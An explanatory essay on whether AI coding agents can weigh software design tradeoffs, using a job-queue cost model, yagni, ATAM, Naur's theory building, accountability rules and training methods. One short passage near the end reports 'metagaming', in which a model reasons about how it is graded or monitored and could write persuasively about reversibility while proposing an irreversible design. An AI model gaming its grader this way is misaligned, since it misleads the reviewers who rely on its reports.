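# Can AI coding agents make the engineering tradeoffs that experienced software engineers make?

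## What an engineering tradeoff is and why context decides it

A coding agent is a language model that works through a software task over many steps. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, checks the results, and continues until it completes the task or stops without finishing. The program around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and a memory of earlier work. At any given moment, the model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the input text it can process at once.

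The files sit in a repository, which stores a program's source code and the history of every change to it. The repository also holds tests, small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. An engineer or agent proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which a reviewer accepts (merges), sends back or rejects. On most projects, the decision is made by a maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase and will have to deal with the effects of any change that is merged.

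An engineering tradeoff is a choice between workable designs in which doing better on one aim, such as speed of delivery, means doing worse on another, such as reliability. Tests can show whether the code does what somebody thought to check, but they seldom settle which of several working designs a project should have. Experienced engineers choose by looking at circumstances mostly outside the code: who will maintain the system, how much money there is, what a failure would do, and how the product is likely to change. These circumstances are the context of the decision (as distinct from a model's context window), and a design that is right in one context can be plainly wrong in another.

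Many tradeoffs set the present against the future. Engineers now use "technical debt" for any future work that comes from choosing a design that was quicker or simpler to build. The term comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a small team that grew a financial product out of a working prototype and rewrote its mature parts many times. It says that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite, and every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. An organisation that never repays can grind to a halt. Cunningham meant debt that a sensible team might well choose to take on, though many people now use the term as a polite word for bad code.

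Whether technical debt is worth taking on depends on how long the code will live and how often people must change it. Martin Fowler, a widely read writer on software design, reports in *Software Architecture Guide* that experienced developers reckon attention to internal quality saves more time than it takes within weeks rather than months, though he concedes that nobody can measure this objectively. On that estimate, the attention may never save time overall on a demo that its owners will delete within days, but it will on a billing system.

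### Team, budget, risk and product

Suppose a website sends a welcome email to each person who signs up. If it sends the email during signup, the visitor has to wait for the email provider. The program can instead record a job, which a background process called a worker picks up a moment later. freeCodeCamp's *How to build a PostgreSQL backed job queue in Go* uses this example. Either of two designs for storing the jobs would work. Design A keeps them in a table in the application's existing database. Design B adds a message broker, a separate service such as RabbitMQ or Kafka that passes messages between programs.

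The right choice depends partly on what the team knows how to run. In *River*, which announces a job queue built on the PostgreSQL database, Leach describes a workplace that depends only on PostgreSQL. If the database has a problem, the engineers can fix it, and nobody has to become expert in a rarely used component. Leach also argues that a database can save a job and the data it needs in a single transaction, so that both are saved or neither is. With a separate queue, a worker may start a job before its data are visible, or the program may crash after saving the data but before sending the job, which is then lost. Leach co-wrote the software and so has a stake in it, but openly describes the drawbacks. At Heroku, a company that hosts web applications, long-running queries left millions of dead rows in the job table and slowed the workers. Heroku kept its database queue anyway, because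 switching was expensive and the benefits still outweighed the trouble. A company whose staff already run a separate queue for three other products would have less reason to avoid using one.

Budget can rule out designs that everybody agrees are good. *Making Architecture Design Decisions* (Kazman, Asundi and Klein, 2002) presents a case study of the core data system of NASA's Earth Observing System, which at the time took in hundreds of gigabytes of raw satellite data a day. Its users and engineers had proposed many desirable changes, but the project manager's annual budget covered only some of them. The manager ranked the changes by the ratio of benefit to cost, aiming to fund them from the top until the money ran out. Under that rule, a good change can go unfunded because others offer more benefit for the same money.

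The same report gives an example of risk. Spare hardware keeps a system available when a part fails. Saving the system's state to disk at intervals also helps keep it available, and may cost more or less. Customers may pay extra for high reliability in anti-lock brakes or medical monitors, and the maker of a telephone switch may face a lawsuit if the switch goes down. The same spare hardware would be a waste of money for a system that manages an office lunch rota, even though the engineering is identical.

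Expected changes to the product are harder to weigh because they haven't happened yet. Morling (2025), in *"You Don't Need Kafka, Just Use Postgres" Considered Harmful*, warns that a low volume of data today may be much larger next week, and repeats the common advice to build for ten times the current load. Kafka spreads work over several machines and recovers automatically if one fails. PostgreSQL sends all writes to a single machine, and moving away from it later means migrating data and rewriting every application that used the old queue. Morling works for Confluent, which sells Kafka services, but accepts PostgreSQL for a plain job queue and objects only to using it as a base for event streaming, where many services read and reread a shared log of events. A reply, *Postgres Kafka and event queues* (2025), describes the opposite worry as the general view among readers of the forum Hacker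 News, that many teams overestimate how far they will have to scale. Neither position rests on measurements. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely growth is, which depends on the particular company and can't be settled by a general argument about databases.

### The job queue in engineer-days

A rough cost model puts these circumstances on one scale:

expected cost = build + running cost + P(outgrown) × migration cost + P(failure) × loss

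P(outgrown) is the probability that the product outgrows the design within the period, and migration cost is the work of moving to another design if that happens. P(failure) is the probability of a serious failure, and loss is the damage it would do. The figures below are illustrative and are given in engineer-days over one year, for a three-person startup and for a firm that processes payments.

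| | Build | Running | Outgrown | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup, A (database) | 3 | 6 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 2 | 17 |
| Startup, B (broker) | 15 | 24 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 | 2 | 41.6 |
| Payments firm, A (database) | 3 | 6 | 0.9 × 120 = 108 | 0.1 × 500 = 50 | 167 |
| Payments firm, B (broker) | 25 | 24 | 0.05 × 120 = 6 | 0.02 × 500 = 10 | 65 |

The startup should keep its jobs in the database, and the payments firm should run a broker. Both designs pass the same tests at both companies, so a reviewer who saw only the code and the test results could not tell the good choice from the one that costs two and a half times as much.

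The reversal does not depend on the exact figures. Even if the startup were certain to outgrow its database within the year, A would come to 41 days, still slightly less than B. At the payments firm, B is the better choice once the chance of outgrowing the database exceeds 5 per cent.

The terms also interact, which makes simple rules of thumb unreliable. Suppose the startup's failure term of 2 days is a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 days. The chance is the same for both designs, because three people who have never run a broker will probably not make it more reliable than the database they know. If the startup's jobs carried payments, so that a failure would lose 500 days, the rule "high stakes, so use the broker" would give the wrong answer, because A comes to 65 days and B to 89.6. B wins, at 49.6 days, only if the team can also cut the broker's failure rate to the payments firm's 2 per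 cent. Growth works similarly. If the startup's chance of outgrowing the database rises from 20 to 90 per cent, A still wins, at 38 days against 41.6, because moving takes only 30 days. If the move also takes 120 days, A rises to 119 days and B wins at 43.4.

A budget limits the total work a company can take on. At the payments firm, building and running the broker takes 49 days of certain work, while the database table takes 9. A company with the same risks but only 30 days available cannot choose the broker this year, whatever the expected cost.

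The model omits benefit, which is tolerable here because both queues deliver the same emails. It also omits the delay to other features while engineers set up a broker, and it uses single numbers for estimates that should be ranges. Kazman and colleagues address this last problem in the method behind the NASA study. After a first ranking, the people involved list the risks to each estimate, replace the single values with ranges, and work out how likely the ranking is to change. They end the first round by checking the result against their intuition.

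### Decisions that a team can take back

Migration cost is the effort of reversing a decision, and it varies greatly between decisions. In a popular image, an Amazon letter to shareholders compares decisions to doors. Someone who chooses wrongly can go back through a two-way door with few if any consequences, but going back through a one-way door is difficult or impossible. The company wants people to make two-way decisions quickly and locally, and one-way decisions more methodically. Jeff Bezos, its founder, thought large companies were prone to "one-size-fits-all" decision-making, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016).

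Software people reached a similar view in a different way. Fowler's guide credits the computer scientist Ralph Johnson with the remark that architecture consists of the decisions you wish you could get right early in a project. People wish that about decisions they expect to be hard to change. *First Kill the Architects* (2003) reports a talk from that year in which Fowler concluded that architects should try to make themselves redundant by finding ways to keep everything changeable. Fowler used database schemas (the definitions of what each table holds) as an example. *Irreversibility breeds complexity* (2006) quotes a magazine column in which Fowler called irreversibility one of the prime drivers of complexity, an idea taken from the economist Enrico Zaninotto.

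Reversibility therefore depends partly on design. Suppose the payments firm writes its application so that all the code reaches the queue through one small module. Moving to a broker later then means rewriting that module, which might take 20 days instead of the 120 assumed before. In the cost model, A's total falls from 167 days to 77 and B's from 65 to 60, so the gap shrinks from 102 days to 17. The gap would close entirely if moving took no time, because the 40 days that B saves on failures equal the 40 extra days it takes to build and run. The module doesn't remove the risk of failure itself, though, and lost payments can't be reversed even if the code can.

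### "You aren't gonna need it"

The best-known argument against building now for growth that may come later is yagni, short for "you aren't gonna need it". The phrase comes from extreme programming, a school of software development that favours short cycles and simple designs. In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Kent Beck recalls that it began when his colleague Chet Hendrickson wanted to build something complicated at once because the simple version would be insufficient in three weeks. Beck kept telling him that he wasn't going to need it, and eventually Hendrickson gave up and walked away.

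In *Yagni*, Fowler (2015) uses an invented insurer to work through the economics of building a feature before it is needed. The insurer's team is writing software to price storm risks for shipping and knows that in six months it will have to price piracy risks too. Fowler counts four costs in deciding whether the team should build piracy pricing now, while it is already working on the pricing code.

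- Build. If the navy wipes out the pirates, all the work on piracy pricing is wasted.
- Delay. Even if the pirates survive, two months spent on piracy are two months in which the firm is not selling storm insurance.
- Carry. The extra code makes the rest of the software harder to change, and might add a couple of weeks to the next component.
- Repair. The team may build the right feature in the wrong way, because in six months it will understand the problem better than it does today.

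Fowler suggests that a speculative feature has at least a two-thirds chance of proving unnecessary. This estimate comes from an analysis of Microsoft products in which only a third of features improved the metrics they were meant to improve. It is somewhat doubtful because a product may need a feature that doesn't improve its target metric, and because a message queue is not much like a feature.

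Beck's post adds an argument from finance, in a passage Beck had a language model write. Waiting is an option that has value, because the team can still build the right structure once it knows what that is. On this view, even a team that guesses correctly loses something, because it gave up the option before it had to.

Fowler puts conditions on Yagni that the slogan tends to leave out. The rule covers only work that adds complexity now for the sake of a later need. Teams still need to maintain the code, because putting work off adds little effort only where the code is easy to change. The policy therefore depends on refactoring (restructuring code without altering what it does) and automated tests. Fowler welcomes precautions that take almost no effort, such as keeping error messages in a lookup table, which makes later translation much easier. Fowler also admits that the rule sometimes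 leaves a team with a difficult change that would have been easy earlier, but thinks such cases are rare and hard to spot in advance.

The job queue example has one company on each side of that line. The startup should apply yagni without hesitation, since it loses 30 days if it guesses wrong. The payments firm has a 90 per cent chance of a 120-day migration, so "you aren't gonna need it" is false for that firm. Iasa Global, an association of architects, complains more generally that slogans like this offer certainty where the real situation is ambiguous. That seems fair, although a team with no slogan will probably overbuild.

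### How the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method brings tradeoffs into the open

Engineers do most of this reasoning in their heads. *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Kazman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) observed that even the best architects relied on hunches, prototypes and experience of other systems, and that firms often chose designs because of business strategy, cost, schedule or available staff. The method, known as ATAM and developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, puts this reasoning in writing before the organisation commits serious money.

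Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, set out nine steps. The payments firm's queue can stand in for the system under review.

1. The leader of the evaluation explains the method to everyone with a stake in the system, who may include customers, users, maintainers, testers and managers.
2. The project manager presents the business goals. Here, losing a payment is unacceptable and the firm expects to grow fast.
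3. The architect presents the proposed design and the constraints on it.
4. The architect names the main approaches in the design, such as "jobs wait in the application's database". Nobody analyses them yet.
5. The evaluators and the project's leaders build a utility tree. Its root is the overall goodness of the system, its branches are qualities such as performance, availability and ease of modification, and its leaves are concrete scenarios: "the database machine fails at peak hour and no payment job is lost". The group marks each leaf high, medium or low, once for importance and once for how hard it looks to achieve. The report's experience is that people cannot make finer distinctions reliably.
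6. The evaluators question the architect about the approaches behind the most important leaves, and record risks, sensitivity points and tradeoff points.
7. A larger group brainstorms further scenarios, including extreme ones, and votes. Each person gets votes equal to 30 per cent of the number of scenarios, so six votes for eighteen.
8. The architect runs the winning scenarios through the design. If they turn up much that is new, the earlier analysis missed something and the group goes back to step 4.
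9. The evaluators present what they found.

A sensitivity point is a property of the design that strongly affects some quality, and a tradeoff point is a property that affects two or more. The report's example is encryption. Stronger encryption improves security but takes more processing time, so the encryption level is a tradeoff point if a confidential message also has a hard deadline. In the queue, the decision to share one database between customers' requests and background jobs is also a tradeoff point. Sharing improves reliability because the program can save a payment and its job together, but it also means a backlog of jobs can slow down the checkout page.

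The evaluation relies heavily on scenarios. Kazman and colleagues reject a requirement such as "the architecture shall be modifiable and robust" because nothing could ever show it to be false, whereas a system can fail to meet a scenario with a number in it. The evaluators also record good decisions together with the assumptions that make them good. For example, they write "one database is enough below this many jobs a second" instead of "one database is enough", so a later engineer can see when that has stopped being true.

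ATAM identifies risks and leaves the choice to the participants. It also doesn't estimate costs. Its creators wrote in 2002 that the biggest tradeoffs in large systems are usually economic and that the method gave no guidance on those, so they added the cost-and-benefit ranking that NASA used. ATAM is also slow, with a sample agenda of one day of meetings, a break of several weeks and two more days of meetings, involving three to fifty stakeholders. That may be worthwhile for a battlefield control system, the report's main case, but for a welcome email it would cost more than the worst possible mistake. Engineers therefore do most tradeoff analysis informally, in minutes, and write little of it down.

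### Noticing, finding out and weighing

Making these choices well takes at least three skills, though good engineers do it so fluently that it looks like one. A person or an agent can have one of these skills without the others.

Noticing means seeing that there is a decision to make. "Send new users a welcome email" is an underspecified task because it states the outcome and leaves the design open. Somebody who writes the first queue that comes to mind has chosen between A and B without knowing it. Fowler says that part of what makes a developer an architect is recognising which elements will cause serious trouble if nobody controls them. ATAM evaluators look for the same gap when they record an important decision the team has not yet made as a risk in itself.

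The next step is to obtain the facts, which are often hard to find. The repository may show which database the application uses, but it probably does not show that the sales team is about to sign a customer ten times the size of any other, or that the only engineer who understands the broker leaves in March. Kazman and colleagues found that requirements for qualities such as performance and availability were typically missing, vague or incomplete, for existing systems as well as planned ones, and much of their method consists of bringing the right people together and asking them. A coding agent has to search for such facts, ask for them or receive them from whoever set the task.

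Once engineers have the facts, they still have to weigh them. An engineer given the startup's numbers should choose the database, but should switch to the broker if given the payments firm's numbers. An engineer can know all the relevant facts and still weigh them badly, for instance by recommending Kafka to everyone.

The three failures look alike from outside because in each case the tests pass and the startup has a broker it did not need, but they call for different remedies. Better documents help someone who lacked the facts, but not someone who would have ignored them. Experiments also differ in which of these failures they can test. If the instructions describe the team, the budget and the expected growth and then ask which queue to use, the experimenter has already noticed the tradeoff and found the relevant facts, so the answer is evidence only about how the agent weighs them.

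## The case that this judgement still belongs to people

Some engineers who no longer write code by hand still make the tradeoffs themselves. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (2026), James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, describes keeping five to ten agent sessions open and usually seeing new code for the first time in a pull request. Before an agent starts, Russo gives it chat threads, documents and past issues, works out a plan with it, and decides how to split the work into changes small enough to review. Russo considers the best models close to senior engineers on tasks with limited scope and clear direction, but bad at identifying when old code needs restructuring rather than another change on top.

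*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) found a similar division in the 2025 writings of four well-known early adopters. Agents could draft specifications and suggest alternatives, but people decided on the architecture, the technology and the boundaries between parts of the system. When the same researchers surveyed a wider group in 2026, agents were doing much more of the work, but people were still accountable for it.

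OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a guide for engineering leaders, sorts each phase of a project into work to delegate, work to review and work to own.

| Phase | The agent does | The team reviews | The team owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A first pass at feasibility, dependencies and ambiguities | Accuracy, effort estimates, less obvious risks | Prioritisation, long-term direction, sequencing, tradeoffs |
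| Design | Project scaffolding, turning mock-ups into components | Conventions, quality, fit with existing systems | Architectural decisions, direction of the user experience |
| Build | A first version of well-specified features | Design choices, performance, security, migration risk | New abstractions, ambiguous requirements, long-term maintainability |

For the welcome email, an agent could report that either queue would work and which services each would touch, and the team would pick one. OpenAI gives two reasons for the last column: some challenges exceed what current models can do, and the organisation keeps final responsibility for planning. The first reason may already be out of date, since the guide cites a measurement from August 2025, when leading models had roughly even odds of completing about two and a quarter hours of work. The second would apply even if the model were perfect.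 OpenAI sells a coding agent, so it has little reason to understate what agents can do, but this division of work also suits a seller that does not want to be responsible for its customers' designs.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The computer scientist Peter Naur made the best-known version of this argument in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documents are by-products. Naur called this understanding a theory, in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

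Programmers who have the theory know more than the documents contain in at least three ways, according to Naur.

- They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world.
- They can justify each part. The justification may cite a design rule, but somebody had to judge that the rule applied.
- They can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and therefore where a change belongs.

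The last of these is the most relevant to tradeoffs. Naur wrote that a programmer can usually make a given change in many correct ways, but only some fit the theory, and the others are patches. Suppose the startup in the earlier example wants to send a reminber email three days after signup. An agent could add a "send after" date to the existing job table, or write a separate script that searches for new users every night. Either would pass the tests. The engineer who built the queue would see at once that the script gives the company a second system for scheduled email, which somebody will have to remember whenever the first one changes.

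Naur's main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on another computer. Group A gave B annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice. In several major cases, B's proposals still did not use facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

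B had the documents, so the story counts against the idea that better documents will solve the problem. But it is only one story, and Naur doesn't report how experienced B's programmers were. Naur also argued more generally that documents must fall short, because programmers need to see when a new demand is like an old one, and nobody can reduce that sense of similarity to rules, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. Computers now recognise faces and tunes by learning from examples instead of following written criteria, so this argument no longer shows that a machine can't have a theory of a program. It still gives some reason to doubt that an engineer can put the whole theory into a written brief.

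Naur's view seems to pose a serious problem for agents that start each task afresh. He held that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He thought a new team would do better to discard the code and solve the problem again. Agents are always in the position of that new team, as Sean Goedecke points out in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) concludes that the programmer is still solely responsible for carrying the theory, because the model doesn't learn during a session.

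Goedecke accepts that memory is a problem for agents but disagrees that they have no theories. Their logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works, which they test and revise, and they sometimes find a bug before Goedecke does. An agent that can work out how a million lines of code behave seems to have much of what Naur described, at least until the session ends.

However, the code is only part of what an engineer has to know. In *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, Mastykarz (2026) gives the example of a request to "add a button" in a mature organisation. Before writing anything, an engineer has to find out which service and which team own the function, why nobody built it before, what security rules apply and what the business is trying to optimise. The answers may be in a colleague's head, and OpenAI concedes in its guide that individuals often hold critical knowledge that isn't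 in any searchable document.

The obvious reply is to give agents the records, and software suits this better than most work. Haidar (2026), in *The Scaffolding Under the Speed*, attributes much of the help that agents get to decades of tools for recording, testing and deploying code, but warns that AI-generated workflows can miss local and tacit knowledge. Russo's agents read chat threads, and the assistant in *Agentic Engineering* keeps text files of facts, past sessions and rules drawn from earlier corrections, so it doesn't start entirely afresh. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and reverses Naur's claim. It argues that because agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in code, where people can inspect it and machines can check it.

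Code is a poor record of reasons, though. The startup's repository shows a job table, but probably not the broker that the team rejected or why. Notes can lose the reason too. *AI Can Write More of the Code* (Picón, 2026) gives the example of a summary that keeps "use a local cache" but drops "because this screen must remain usable without connectivity". An agent that reads the shorter version can't tell when the decision has stopped making sense. One remedy is the architectural decision record, a short note of what a team decided, why, and what it turned down. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) recommends writing down this kind of information when the decision is made, because it can be impossible to recover later.

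Human teams don't reliably keep this knowledge either. Storey taught a student team that had stalled by week eight of a course because simple changes kept breaking its product. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. In companies, the only person who understands a system may leave. An agent with good records could well have more information about a ten-year-old billing system than anyone still on the staff. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) weakens this reply somewhat by distinguishing the loss of a theory that somebody once had from the case of code that an agent wrote and nobody studied, where there may never have been a theory to pass on.

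Better models would remove part of this argument. Goedecke expects the next big advance to be a way for agents to keep a theory for weeks, perhaps by updating the model itself. An agent that could do this would no longer be in the new team's position. But even a more capable agent would not know about a large customer the sales team hasn't mentioned to anyone. It might know to ask, but somebody would have to answer, so this part of the argument depends as much on the company as on the model.

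### Who answers for the decision

A page said to come from a 1979 IBM training course reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The page's origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, relays an account that a flood destroyed the original, and IBM's archivists could not find a copy. Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, makes the same case for software, arguing that because people can unplug an AI system but cannot fine or imprison it, a person has to be accountable where a mistake could lose money or kill people.

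Authority and accountability would be reasons to keep a decision with a person even if a model chose equally well. Suppose a model and a payments firm's chief engineer would always choose the same job queue. If the firm keeps jobs in its database instead of using a message broker, it accepts a higher risk of failure, and some of the harm would fall on customers whose payments are lost. The authority to accept that risk on other people's behalf comes from a position in the firm, not from good judgement alone. If payments are lost, someone has to explain the choice, compensate the customers and repair the design. An engineer who expects to do all that has a strong reason to check the assumptions first.

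The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, treat accountability for code as separate from the ability to write it. Their *AI Coding Assistants* rules forbid an agent from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. Only a human can add it, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution. Yet the same rules require an assistant that finds a bug to write a fix as well, on the grounds that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it.

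Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 supplier policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently make users responsible for whether the output is correct and lawful. Anthropic's terms, for example, limit its total liability to the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. Treude thinks this makes sense when a person supervises closely, but doubts that it does when an agent plans and carries out large changes alone.

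But whoever deploys the agent can be held accountable for its choices without making each one. The California Legislature took this approach in Assembly Bill 316, which came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Company directors already answer for designs they have never seen. The argument therefore establishes only that a person must decide what to leave to the agent and take responsibility for the result, not that a person must choose the queue.

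Ewerlöf partly accepts this, since how much effort a team should spend on understanding code depends on how much risk it can tolerate. Teams may not need to read the code for prototypes, personal tools or throwaway automation at all. For other software, the right amount of effort depends on how many people a failure would affect, whether the design would limit the damage and how soon anyone would notice.

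People can also approve code they don't fully understand. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) understood the expected output but not all of the implementation, and still accepted the code and ran the tests. *Looks Fine to Me* concludes that leaving final approval to the user is not enough for meaningful responsibility. A company that makes an engineer approve forty agent-written changes a day has someone to blame for mistakes, but the engineer probably reviews the changes with little of the care that accountability is meant to encourage.

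Better models would not refute this argument, because it does not depend on how often they make mistakes. But if agents came to lose far fewer payments than engineers do, a firm that insisted on human choice would be asking its customers to accept the extra losses. The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), published in the same year as the IBM page, that evidence about what computers do should form a significant part of the answer to that question.

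### Deciding as a way of understanding the problem

Ewerlöf also argues that code is "a side artifact of reaching clarity", and that engineers can't hand their understanding over to AI. An engineer who builds the welcome-email queue soon has to ask what should happen if the email provider is down for an hour, or if somebody signs up twice, neither of which was covered in the request. The engineer may then learn that the company really wants to confirm people's addresses, which makes a lost email matter much more and changes the tradeoff between the two queues.

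Storey describes the mechanism as a loop. Developers have a model of the problem and a model of the system, and they use each to correct the other as they work. If an AI builds the solution, the loop breaks and their model of the problem stops improving. Turnbull (2026), in *Why write code in 2026*, reports something similar from experience. AI generates the vast majority of Turnbull's code, but Turnbull still writes some by hand to think, and feels less ownership of code after only reading and approving it. Difficulty building on code by hand is also a warning that the design is fragile.

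Yagni relies partly on a team learning about the problem while it waits before building a feature. If an agent does all the work in the meantime, the team may understand the problem little better than before, which would make waiting less useful.

The argument also counts against two other views that leave the judgement to people. OpenAI's division of work assumes that a team can keep the decisions and hand over the building, and a popular slogan is that coding was always the easy part. Rašić (2026), in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, asks why product managers don't earn more than developers if the slogan is true. Salaries can't settle the question, because developers also made many of the design decisions. But if engineers find out what to build partly by building it, then coding was never a separate, easy part, and a team that delegates all of it will make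 worse decisions about the rest.

How much worse is uncertain. Goedecke admits to understanding a system in less detail than when writing every line, but points out that every programmer's understanding leaves something out, such as how the operating system works. Goedecke rejects about 80 per cent of agents' output at a glance because it doesn't fit that understanding, and turns about half of the rest into pull requests. These are one engineer's estimates, but an engineer who no longer understood the system would presumably accept more. However, Goedecke could be drawing on knowledge from years of writing code by hand, which a newcomer who starts with agents won't have.

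More capable models would probably make the loss of understanding worse, because people would have fewer chances to learn. Whether that matters depends on what they need the understanding for. If agents could maintain a sound theory of the system and a firm were willing to let them choose, its engineers could know as little about the queue as most of them now know about the compiler. They would still have to know what they wanted from it, and according to Ewerlöf, people discover that by doing the work.

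## The case that agents are acquiring this judgement

If people discover what they want from software by building it, agents may be able to learn from building it too. On this view, design judgement is a skill like debugging, which models used to be poor at, and it will improve with more data and better training, much as a junior engineer's judgement improves through years of reviews and failures.

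OpenAI makes this case to customers in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for the model it released in September 2026. It invites them to delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment" and says the model is better than its predecessors at "making the right call" when instructions leave room for interpretation. According to OpenAI, the model fills routine gaps from context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and meanwhile continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate, "but waits for your input on consequential decisions".

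This claim is mostly about noticing decisions and finding out facts, and it leaves much of the weighing to the customer. It also assumes the agent can tell a routine decision from a consequential one. A request for a job queue may read the same at the startup and the payments firm, but the wrong queue costs the payments firm about four times as much as it costs the startup. If the agent treats the payments firm's queue as routine, it makes the more expensive mistake without asking anyone.

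Some early users made stronger claims than OpenAI. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, ran more than 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) through Astra on practical tasks and placed it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said that Astra's code "requires less iteration to reach production quality", in a comment that OpenAI chose for its announcement. Reviewers often send code back over its design, so fewer rounds of review would be some evidence of better judgement. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki made a more modest claim. According to Latent Space, he called Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted, and interns rarely get to choose a system's architecture.

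### How training could teach a model to weigh designs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. These can include design documents, code reviews and accounts of failures, such as Heroku's trouble with dead rows in its job table. A model can better predict how such an account continues if it has learned something about which designs cause which failures. Pretraining can therefore teach it which considerations engineers raise, and it covers far more systems than anyone could work on in a career.

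Public writing is a weaker guide to which consideration should win. Kafka and PostgreSQL both have well-written public arguments in their favour, and a model can learn to reproduce either side fluently without learning which advice suits a given firm. Companies also write up their dramatic failures and largest systems more readily than a simple database table that served forty users for six years. The facts that decided a choice, such as the budget or who was about to resign, usually stay private.

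Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better ones more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes models learning in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. In one common form of the method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt has an advantage:

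advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the task is the welcome email, the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them, and four of eight attempts use a database table while four use a broker. If all eight pass, the average reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and training doesn't change which queue the model tends to choose. If two of the broker attempts fail because the broker didn't start, the average is 0.75. The table attempts' advantages then add up to 1 and the broker attempts' to −1. Training therefore favours the table at the payments firm as much as at the startup, although the failures had nothing to do with growth or risk.

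Tests can teach a tradeoff when a program can measure both sides of it before the task ends. One of OpenAI's evaluations gives an agent a single graphics processor and a program that trains a small language model. The agent has to reach a set quality as fast as it can, and its score is

(baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

with a minimum of zero. An agent that cuts an hour to 15 minutes scores 0.75, slightly more than the best human solution, at 0.72. A lab could use the same formula as a training reward, and a model would learn from it how to balance speed against quality. But the formula has no term for whether the next engineer will be able to follow the program.

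*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, developed with more than 20 open-source maintainers. The benchmark grades each change against a rubric. Some of the criteria are blockers, which cover faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Programs check what they can, such as whether a change touches unrelated files, and a language model grades qualities such as readability and sound design.

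For the job queue, the startup's rubric could fail any design that adds a new service to run, while the payments firm's could fail any design that loses jobs when the database machine fails. An agent that always used a simple table would pass the startup's rubric and fail the payments firm's, so training would favour an agent that chose a design to suit each company's circumstances. Training with a single rubric for every company would instead teach the agent to use the same design everywhere.

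An agent trained on a rubric learns the judgement of whoever wrote it, prejudices included. Lu and colleagues call rubric design "inherently subjective" and checked their rubrics extensively. Each rubric's author wrote a deliberately lazy or wrong solution to see whether it would pass, a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail, and four more that should score at different points between 0 and 100 per cent. These checks can show that a rubric misstates the maintainer's opinion, but not that the opinion itself is wrong.

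Models may also learn about the grader. OpenAI tracks what it calls metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning discusses how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. An agent that has learned what graders like to read could write persuasively about reversibility while proposing a design that can't be reversed.

Good rubrics are expensive too. Cognition's 150 tasks took more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of one person's work. Training would probably need many more tasks. Having models do the grading can save money, and OpenAI described Astra as its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But a grader with poor design judgement would pass that judgement on to the model being trained.

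### Costs that arrive after the reward

The main objection to this case is that training tasks are too short to expose many bad designs. A task lasts hours or perhaps days, and then the grader computes a reward. A bad design often causes problems only months later, when traffic grows, a colleague leaves or a customer wants something new. The reward doesn't reflect those later problems, so training can't discourage the choices that cause them.

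At the payments firm, a reward that favoured quick, simple work would teach the agent to choose the database table, because it takes 3 days to build and the broker takes 25. The reward would not include the later work, which is 164 days for the table and 40 for the broker. With that work included, the table takes 102 days more than the broker.

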